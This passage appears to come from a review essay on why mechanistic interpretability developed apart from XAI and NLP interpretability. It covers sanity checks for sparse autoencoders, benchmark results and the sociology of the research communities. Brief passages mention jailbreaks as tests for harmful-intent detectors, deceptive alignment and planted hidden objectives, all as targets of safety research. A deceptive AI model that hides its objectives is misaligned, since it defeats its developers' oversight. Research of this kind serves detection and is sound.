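The topics overlap, since a paper on sparse autoencoders can also count as mechanistic. Less than 1% of papers at the three main conferences dealt with speech, and about 2% dealt with tracing outputs to training data. The CVPR and ACL columns are less reliable than they look. The survey identified 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but most of the published percentages are consistent with totals of only 26 and 56. If so, the 19% of CVPR papers with user studies amounts to five papers.

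At the three main conferences, papers that claim to test faithfulness are about five times as common as papers with user studies. Some of this gap arises because the sample includes mechanistic papers, which seldom involve users. But even if none of the mechanistic papers included a user study, the share of the remaining papers with one would be under 14%. If the concept-based papers also had no user studies and didn't overlap with the mechanistic papers, excluding both groups would raise the share only to about a fifth.

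This does not fit well with a simple contrast between one community that tests people and another that tests models. It also casts doubt on Biecek and Samek's complaint that reviewers often expect a user study for every new method, at least at these conferences, where most accepted papers evidently did not include one. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not survey. The sharpest difference in standards may therefore be between those conferences and machine learning as a whole, with much of XAI on the same side as the mechanistic researchers.

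Practitioners don't seem to have a settled standard either. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 70.6%, but the people who used it named 16 different techniques. Only four people (11.8%) had used mechanistic interpretability. Respondents often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and less often because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

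To check whether explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% ran sanity checks, 35.3% used a quantitative metric and 11.8% did a user study. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated correctness, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had trouble explaining results to end users. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

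### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders also need a test of whether their features are real, and the usual tests turned out to have a weakness similar to that of saliency maps. Safety researchers had good reason to expect their methods to avoid this problem, because those methods worked with the network's own activations.

Researchers who use a language model to describe the features can also automate the checking of those descriptions. The model receives new texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. If its predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

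Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models. The score fell almost to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a fresh random representation, so it carried some information, but it couldn't reliably detect whether the network had learned anything.

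A likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for the word "bank", and the description "the word 'bank'" will be accurate. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The autoencoder's features partly reflected the text, much as the output of guided backpropagation had partly reflected the picture.

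Mechanistic researchers had already tried this check in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger difference in small models, so the earlier result was probably right for its model but did not hold for larger ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so the features they recovered could be checked against the true ones. In a version where most features were rare, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, Top-k, recovered 43%.

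For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. These constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. One constraint was fairly mild, since it let each feature direction move until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training. The results show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, though they don't show that trained features are random.

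### AxBench and the DeepMind results

Researchers can also judge a method by testing whether a simpler one does the same task better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the detection task, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was an average of the three that penalizes any low rating.

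| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
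| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Difference in means is about the simplest supervised method there is. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders at both tasks. Prompting the model was far better than either method at steering it towards a concept.

Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad feature labels caused much of the shortfall. Simple word counts reached 0.914, so the test mostly rewarded noticing characteristic words. A hidden objective would probably be harder to spot that way. Integrated gradients, a standard XAI method, did worse than guessing, although it was designed to explain predictions, not to detect concepts.

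In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to safety work. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised a request with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. An autoencoder should have helped here, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

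An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded useful information.

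The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It cited several negative results, including AxBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The latter found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets. According to a forum post about that project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

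Smith and colleagues deliberately chose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. This was a considerable change of standard for people who had hoped to find a model's true concepts. The new standard is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded tests, except that the user is a safety engineer instead of a loan officer.

### Replies from defenders of autoencoders

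Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They matched features to the topic tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA result in AxBench but still trailed prompting. They also found that turning up a feature chosen only because it responds to a topic usually pushes the model towards that topic, which correlation alone would not guarantee.

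This is a real improvement, but part of it may come from the concepts being easier, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The method also requires labelled data, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is more useful in research than in products, because it damages the model in a controlled way.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an answer to the random-network result as well. It trained several autoencoders from different random starts and counted how many features reappeared. The share was large for a trained GPT-2 and far smaller for a random one, even though automatic interpretation could still give the random model's features high scores. Measuring how many features reappear therefore separates the trained model from the random one, but it also flags a substantial minority of features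 in trained models as unstable.

Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures, where nobody yet knows what to train a probe to detect. Auditing games can test that use directly, because the researchers who planted the objective in the model know the right answer.

### Proposals for shared standards in 2026

Several groups have responded by proposing rules for the whole field. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five things about any mechanistic claim: whether its attribution scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it still holds with new random seeds and rephrased prompts, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. To test the last, they suggest measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.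 DARPA's teams were looking for these kinds of benefit. Barez and colleagues concede that human studies are slow and expensive, and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for explainability papers that overlaps with this a good deal. It calls for a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test suited to the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They intend it mainly for methods meant to help somebody, and exempt work on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. Safety-motivated interpretability doesn't fit that exemption well, because its purpose is to help someone decide whether a model is safe.

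Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of mechanistic papers, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, since a study could meet every item and still be wrong. One draft guideline is to run every method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that its results get worse. They cite the 2018 paper on saliency maps for this guideline.

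## Fourth explanation: separate venues, training routes and social networks

In 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed that mechanistic researchers should routinely test their methods on random models, a check that saliency researchers had published at NeurIPS in 2018. One possible explanation for the eight-year delay is that researchers mostly read, cite and hire people they already know, and the two programmes recruited different people. This is simpler than an explanation based on language models or hidden objectives, neither of which obviously accounts for the delay. If it is right, the two programmes could have drifted apart even with the same goals, models and standards of evidence.

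### Two communities and one kind of model

The division between mechanistic and NLP researchers is a good test of this explanation, because the other explanations explain little of it. Both groups studied language models, trained probes on activations and intervened on internal parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the division a historical accident, in which a movement with new aims in computer vision moved into language without engaging the researchers already pursuing similar aims there.

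Many NLP researchers had trouble finding an audience for work on interpretability until 2018, when the BlackboxNLP workshop began. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any computational linguistics conference, and in 2020 the ACL conference gave interpretability its own track. A student who entered the field through these venues would probably have had a supervisor in computational linguistics and reviewers who knew the earlier work on probing.

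The mechanistic community developed in other venues. Its early work appeared in Distill, an online journal that published the Circuits thread, and then on Anthropic's website. Its members talked on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites popular with people who worry about existential risk from AI, and on Discord and Slack. They also met at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested, when many didn't know the community existed.

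Mechanistic researchers then began publishing at conferences, and NLP researchers complained publicly about the papers. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, but Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had used the technique in 2020. The guide also classified activation patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper, which relied on it, as non-mechanistic. Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste, which are traits of a community more than of a method.

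Missed citations mainly hurt the people who aren't cited, but missed warnings can also waste other people's work. By 2018 NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues reported a very similar result for sparse autoencoders in 2025. A researcher who had learned the subject from the probing literature would have had good reason to try a random network early on. Bricken and colleagues did try one in 2023, though, so the separation hadn't hidden the idea completely.

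The way Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers weakens their evidence. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if those authors have close ties to the ACL community. Groups defined this way will differ socially whatever caused the split. Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of who published where doesn't depend on this classification, but the complaints about reinvention are social media posts by people on one side of the dispute.

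### Where XAI researchers publish

User-facing XAI also has its own venues. Studies of how people use explanations often appear at conferences on human-computer interaction, such as CHI. Work on discrimination and accountability appears at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. An annual World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence began in 2023.

XAI researchers also publish many new methods at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where mechanistic researchers now submit their work, so the two programmes' venues differ most for research on users. A team that has tested explanations on loan officers may choose CHI because its reviewers know how to judge experiments with people, while a team that has found a circuit would have little reason to submit it there. In such cases, researchers choose the venue to suit their goal, so separate venues can't be the original cause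 of the split. They can still sustain it, because a circuit researcher who never attends CHI will rarely hear how people misread explanations.

### Too slow for short timelines

Safety researchers had practical reasons to avoid academic publishing. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes several researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel they have no time for writing.

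This better explains why safety researchers avoided journals than why they chose forums. Machine-learning researchers in general post papers on preprint servers before peer review. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preprint in January 2025, eight months before the journal TMLR published it. A preprint is nearly as fast to publish as a forum post and much more likely to reach an NLP researcher.

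A paper for a machine-learning venue does take longer to write, however. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023), an academic who works on AI safety, recounts asking safety researchers outside academia why they didn't write up their work for such venues. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that funders should perhaps insist on readable outputs. Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat", because outsiders have to go through existing members to enter the area, and more skilled competitors are less likely to turn up.

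Several people who replied to the post thought this was unfair, because anyone can follow a link to a forum post, whereas many journal articles are behind a paywall. One suggested that people find academic formatting tedious and exaggerate its drawbacks to avoid doing it. Another, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, argued that the forum was better because experts discuss posts publicly and within days, whereas they discuss journal articles in private. But a commenter who had shown forum posts to machine-learning researchers reported that the researchers didn't recognise the author and assumed there was a reason for that.

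The last reply points to a problem on the academic side, though each side could dismiss the other's credentials. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded AI alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough.

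### Publication as a possible danger

Some safety researchers had a reason for secrecy that XAI researchers rarely face. Understanding better how networks work might help people build more powerful ones, and so bring forward the danger the research is meant to prevent. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) proposed a compromise in which researchers would first show work that might advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

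Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability was especially suitable for academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety work, and they did not argue for a general retreat from academia. They knew of very few cases in which interpreting a particular network had led to a more capable one. But they expected the risk of advancing capabilities to grow as the tools improved, because insights that help people align a model could also help them improve it.

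The opinions collected on whether to publish interpretability research varied widely. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that would share research freely among its members but not outside it. Stephen Casper noted that techniques for making models more interpretable usually make them less capable, and that research too dangerous to publish is often better left undone. Nanda opposed secrecy, wanted academics to join the field, and said that newcomers worried far too much about whether to publish.

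Under Soares's plan, the separation from academia would have been deliberate, but the field took the course Nanda favored. Hobbhahn and Chan published their post in April 2023, and mechanistic researchers began appearing regularly at academic conferences around the middle of that year. Fear of advancing AI capabilities may have delayed some papers and kept others private, but it can't explain much of the gap that remained afterwards.

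### MATS and the road into the field

New researchers also learned the subject in different places. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has paired early-career researchers with mentors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications had risen about 20-fold in three years and that admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

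A physics graduate might join such a programme, take a project from a mentor in the community, post the results on LessWrong and find a job at a safety organisation without ever meeting a computational linguist. The reading lists might not introduce them to earlier NLP work either, since popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often began their coverage of language models with work from 2021 or 2022, when the NLP field had already run its own workshop for several years.

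Personal ties also matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone already known than to vet a stranger. The same donors, many of them close to the effective altruism movement, fund both much of the training and the organisations that hire its graduates. Transformer discloses that one of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, which might have given it a reason to be less critical of the system than it was.

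A close network can also direct many people towards one idea. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, other groups quickly published many follow-up studies, although NLP researchers had been working on sparse encodings since at least 2018. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His explanation is probably too simple, because Google DeepMind's team also took up autoencoders, then gave them a lower priority when its own experiments went badly.

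The popularity of mechanistic interpretability has also drawn in NLP researchers. Prospective students ask about it and funding is available, so many established researchers now use the term for their own work, possibly without changing what they do. Rising counts of "mechanistic" papers therefore partly measure relabelling.

### Renamed or reinvented?

In 2023 Casper, an MIT researcher who knew the safety community well, accused it of isolating itself. He described a field concentrated in a few places and connected through personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature, and had heard some speak rather dismissively of "traditional interpretability".

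To show how much they were missing, Casper pointed to a survey of interpretability methods that he had helped write in 2022. One of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and the safety community's work made up a significant part of only four. These figures measure the range of topics rather than the amount or quality of research, and they depend on how Casper and his co-authors divided the subject. Still, a newcomer who read only safety researchers' work would have seen little about most of the survey's topics.

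Casper's more serious charge was that safety researchers had renamed or repeated existing work. These were some of his comparisons:

| Work by safety researchers | Earlier or parallel work |
|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons and superposition | "Entanglement", a term Bengio and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2012 |
| Softmax linear units (2022), which make neurons in a layer compete | Lateral inhibition, a form of which AlexNet already used in 2012 |
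| Contrast-consistent search (2022) | Contrastive probing without labels |
| Detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims | Detecting trojans, also called backdoors |

Even the newer terms for entanglement had precedents. In 2016, Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in work on words with several meanings, and Amodei credits them with the basic idea. Casper noted that the first Circuits essay mentioned the entanglement literature only once, without a citation, but Elhage and colleagues covered it much more thoroughly in 2022.

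Contrast-consistent search trains a classifier on a model's activations for pairs of true and false statements. Casper thought the approach promising, but objected that its inventors called the classifier a probe without engaging with the research on probing, and gave the method a name that obscured the connection. Researchers searching for "probing" might therefore miss the paper, and its readers might never learn what was already known about how probes fail.

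Many of the replies agreed. One commenter added that safety researchers who had developed a way to test hypotheses about circuits had not engaged deeply with closely related work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another was just moving into interpretability and had spent the previous week reading the XAI literature.

Others thought Casper had overreached. He had also likened circuit research to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and one critic replied that this analogy doesn't make circuit research a "reinvention". The same critic defended work on toy problems, which has led to useful theories in many sciences. Someone else called it a stretch to equate deception with trojans. A trojan detector looks for a model that behaves very differently when given a certain cue, whereas deceptive behaviour may be much less distinct. A third commenter strongly downvoted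 the post because they thought reframing and even reinventing ideas is valuable in itself.

Superposition is probably the best example in favour of reframing. "Entangled" could describe any layer whose neurons mix several concepts, including the AlexNet layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, where reversing the rotation would separate the concepts again. "Superposition" applies only when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can fully separate them. The new term therefore added a hypothesis about why neurons mix concepts and implied a remedy other than rotation.

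That defends the concept, but Casper's complaint was mostly about the missing connections. Olah and colleagues could have introduced superposition and explained in a paragraph how it differed from entanglement. Without that paragraph, two groups worked on overlapping problems under different names, and each was less likely to find the other's results.

### The workshop that ICML rejected

Some people in the safety community think academics have also shut them out. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei complains of "substantial cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability in academia, citing reports that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on "seemingly pretextual grounds". He writes "If true" before calling the behaviour shortsighted.

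He doesn't mention the year or the reasons given, but he probably meant the 2025 conference. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) dates the essay to April 2025, and ICML was due to notify workshop organisers on 18 March. The field's first ICML workshop took place in 2024.

The chairs of ICML don't appear to have explained this decision in public, but their general rules allow for several innocent reasons. In its call for workshop proposals, ICML asks for novelty and prefers the first "or perhaps second" edition of a workshop to long-running ones. It also warns that several proposals on similar themes often get high scores, so many good ones will be rejected. A second workshop on mechanistic interpretability would still have been fairly new, so its age is a weak reason for rejection. Competition from a similar proposal is more plausible. *Is interpretability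 for control or for science*, an attendee's account, describes a workshop on "Actionable Interpretability" at ICML 2025, so the organisers had not excluded the subject.

Rejection was also common. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals for its 2025 conference. ICML received about 150 proposals that year and 247 the next, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). Neu and Paquette describe narrowing the 247, without outside reviewers, to about 70 that they were confident would all have made great workshops. They then chose 44, partly by their "personal taste as scientists". In some cases they had to choose between a returning group of organisers and a new group proposing the same topic.

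A process this subjective could easily hide prejudice, but it could also produce a baffling rejection without any. Later decisions make lasting hostility unlikely. NeurIPS hosted the second mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2025, and *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that more than 600 people attended. ICML accepted the third as one of its 44 workshops for 2026, and Paquette had been a workshop chair in both years.

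### Networks as cause and as result

If separate venues had been the main reason the two groups stayed apart, the recent move into academic conferences should have brought them together. Mechanistic interpretability researchers once shared most of their findings on forums, but they now send hundreds of papers to a single academic workshop. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Some of this growth is probably due to AI-written papers, since single-author submissions rose from about 9% to 24% of the total and an AI-text detector flagged these more often than average.

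The people have also become more mixed. The organisers of the 2024 workshop invited David Bau, lead author of the network dissection paper, to speak alongside Olah. In their announcement, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, they welcomed submissions that weren't "traditional" mechanistic work. One of the organisers was Geiger, whose research on causal abstraction had supposedly been neglected by safety researchers. At a NeurIPS workshop later that year, Fernanda Viégas gave a talk on a user-centred approach to interpretability and then joined a panel with Nanda and Geiger. Sharkey and colleagues include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety non-profits and universities. Bau and Casper are among them, as is Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on both concept vectors and toy models of superposition.

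Some of these contacts are old. Wattenberg's career and Olah's 2019 keynote at a workshop on explainable AI show that the early researchers were familiar with user-facing XAI, so separate networks can't have completely cut the founders off from it at the start. The gap seems to have widened as newcomers arrived through forums and training programmes, knowing the founders' work but not the people and papers the founders had known.

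Many of those newcomers came because they thought AI might cause a catastrophe, which led them to LessWrong and MATS instead of a linguistics department. To that extent, the social split resulted from different goals. But fear of catastrophe doesn't explain ignoring research on probing, which would have helped anyone hoping to detect a deceptive model. XAI researchers who looked for hidden flaws in image classifiers also had a similar purpose, yet they belonged to a different community. Goals may have determined which community people joined, but habit and acquaintance then had a separate influence on whose work they read.

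Mechanistic researchers' choice of conferences since 2023 also suggests that habit matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that these researchers had begun to engage with general machine-learning conferences but still did not engage with the NLP tracks and workshops devoted to the same problems. Speed probably doesn't explain the difference, since the general conferences also take months to review a paper. ACL's restrictions on preprints discouraged some people, but ACL had dropped them by 2024. Belinkov had also publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit, and BlackboxNLP had put some of them on a 2023 panel about the divide.

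Some of the distance from user-facing XAI is still deliberate. When the organisers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision appealed for money on the funding site Manifund, they introduced their subject as going beyond "traditional XAI methods". They drew this distinction even though they were returning to vision models, on which the two programmes had once shared tools.

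## Which explanation fits the evidence best

An Anthropic researcher who traces circuits and an XAI researcher who writes explanations for refused loan applicants differ in their goals, the models they study, their standards of evidence and the people they know. Comparing the two can't show which difference matters most, because all four explanations predict that they will work separately. Groups that share only some of these features with mechanistic researchers are more informative.

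### Three groups close to mechanistic interpretability

NLP interpretability researchers studied the same language models as the mechanistic community, with similar methods, but had different motives and went to different conferences. Validation-oriented XAI researchers, whom Biecek and Samek call the RED culture, looked for hidden flaws, often in the kind of image classifier that the Circuits group studied until 2021. The developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method from 2015, came from this culture and have recently begun studying the internals of language models.

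The table gives what each explanation predicts about contact between these groups and mechanistic researchers.

| Main cause | NLP interpretability, 2021–23 | Validation-oriented XAI, around 2020 | Relevance-propagation researchers, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Apart | Together | Apart until they adopt safety aims |
| Models | Together | Together | Contact soon after they move to language models |
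| Evidence | Mostly together | Mostly together | Contact once they test explanations by intervening |
| Venues and networks | Apart | Apart | Contact through shared co-authors or meetings |
| **What happened** | Apart | Apart | Little sign of contact in early 2024, joint work by August 2025 |

Only the explanation based on venues and networks fits both of the first two groups, the NLP researchers and the XAI debuggers. A difference in goals fits the NLP researchers but not the debuggers, because the Circuits group was not yet writing about concealed objectives in 2020. A difference in standards of evidence fits little better, because the debuggers cared about faithfulness to the model and, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers who studied single neurons confirmed their findings with causal interventions.

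This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people usually identify these communities by who knows whom. A harder test is to look at what happens when researchers change topics.

### Relevance propagation reaches language models

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed:

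$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of a lower neuron, $w_{ji}$ is the weight connecting it to upper neuron $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to that upper neuron, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an upper neuron has a relevance of 8 and three lower neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1 to its input. The total input is 4, so the lower neurons receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8.

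With layer-wise relevance propagation, an analyst can trace relevance back to the input pixels or words, or stop at a layer in between. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped at intermediate layers to score a transformer's attention heads, so this XAI method reached language researchers two years before the Circuits group did.

Transformers were still a poor fit for it. An attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the older rules for dividing relevance there could be unstable or unfaithful. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions also skipped the blocks of ordinary neurons. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derived new rules for attention and tested them on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, where the scores were more faithful than those of competing methods.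 Two members of the team, Lapuschkin and Samek, had worked on the horse classifier and its copyright tag five years earlier.

Achtibat and colleagues also used relevance to find individual neurons. The model completed a sentence about where "ice bears" live with "Arctic". They changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off a neuron associated with cold and activating others. This is only a demonstration, but it meets the two conditions that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work, which are examining a model's internals and intervening on them. Yet *AttnLRP*'s review of earlier research covers perturbation, attention and backpropagation methods, and leaves out circuits and activation patching. The paper appeared at ICML 2024, which also hosted the mechanistic community's first ICML workshop.

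In January 2025 much of the same team published a tool for auditing whole networks. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe how it works:

1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most, and crop them to the relevant part.
2. Feed the crops to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in one shared space, and average the results into a single vector for the neuron.
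3. Compare this vector with written lists of valid and spurious concepts for a class.
4. Use relevance scores to see which neurons the classifier relies on, and inspect any important neuron that matches neither list.

Dreyer and colleagues audited a classifier and found that, for the class "ox", it relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, as well as on horns and fur. They then generated pictures with all three background features but no ox. In more than half of them, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers. They also found spurious or background features in all 26 of the other classes they audited.

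Step 4 looks for concepts that nobody thought to list, which safety researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would let them do. Dreyer and colleagues had other reasons for wanting this. They cite the EU AI Act and compare neural networks unfavourably with aeroplanes, whose parts engineers can check one by one. Their tool is limited in finding unlisted concepts because a neuron with several meanings may match no concept well, and a person still has to interpret whatever is left unmatched.

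### A joint paper with Neel Nanda

The clearest contact came in August 2025. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought relevance-propagation researchers from Berlin together with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's mechanistic team. They wanted to improve attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for activation patching. Activation patching needs a new run for every component, whereas the shortcut needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all of them. It multiplies the change in a component's activation $n$ by the gradient of the output score $\mathcal{L}$. Relevance patching replaces that gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from relevance propagation:

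$$\hat{c}_{\text{gradient}} = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}, \qquad \hat{c}_{\text{relevance}} = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \rho$$

Across eight language models, relevance patching matched the results of real activation patching better than the gradient version did. The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who received an object. In the most extreme case highlighted, the blocks of ordinary neurons in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for the gradient version.

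It is still an approximation because its rules treat each head's attention weights as fixed. They can trace relevance through the name that an induction head copies, but not through the matching step that led the head to that name.

The timing counts against two of the explanations. Relevance-propagation researchers in Berlin were studying the internals of language models by February 2024, but the joint paper came 18 months later, so having the same models was not enough. The researchers don't seem to have adopted new goals either. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) gave reliable real-world use as the motive for explaining another type of language model, and *RelP* discusses interpreting, trusting and controlling models in its introduction.

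The explanations based on researcher networks and standards of evidence both fit better, since the work gained a co-author from mechanistic interpretability and a mechanistic test at the same time. Nanda may have supplied the test, or a shared technical problem may have brought the researchers together. One collaboration isn't enough to show which came first.

### The view that only the labels differ

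There may never have been a deep split to explain. In 2024 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that mechanistic interpretability seemed to differ from other interpretability mainly in its authors' social networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as XAI that explains a model after training and is specific to that model. Moshkovitz and colleagues count both feature attribution and sparse autoencoders as XAI and complain that explanations of either kind rarely influence real workflows.

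This is largely right as a description of methods. Both fields now use relevance propagation, as does Anthropic's J++ lens. Much of the apparent difference between a "concept", a "feature" and a "direction" is also just vocabulary.

The claim that the two fields differ only in name is less convincing about their researchers than about their methods. A classification of methods doesn't show which researchers read each other's work, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka themselves write that mechanistic interpretability developed separately from other interpretability methods. If only the names had differed, mechanistic researchers would have recognised the earlier work on probing and on random networks as relevant to their own. Renaming the methods also wouldn't make a list of attention heads useful to someone who has been refused a loan.

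### Convergence in 2025 and 2026

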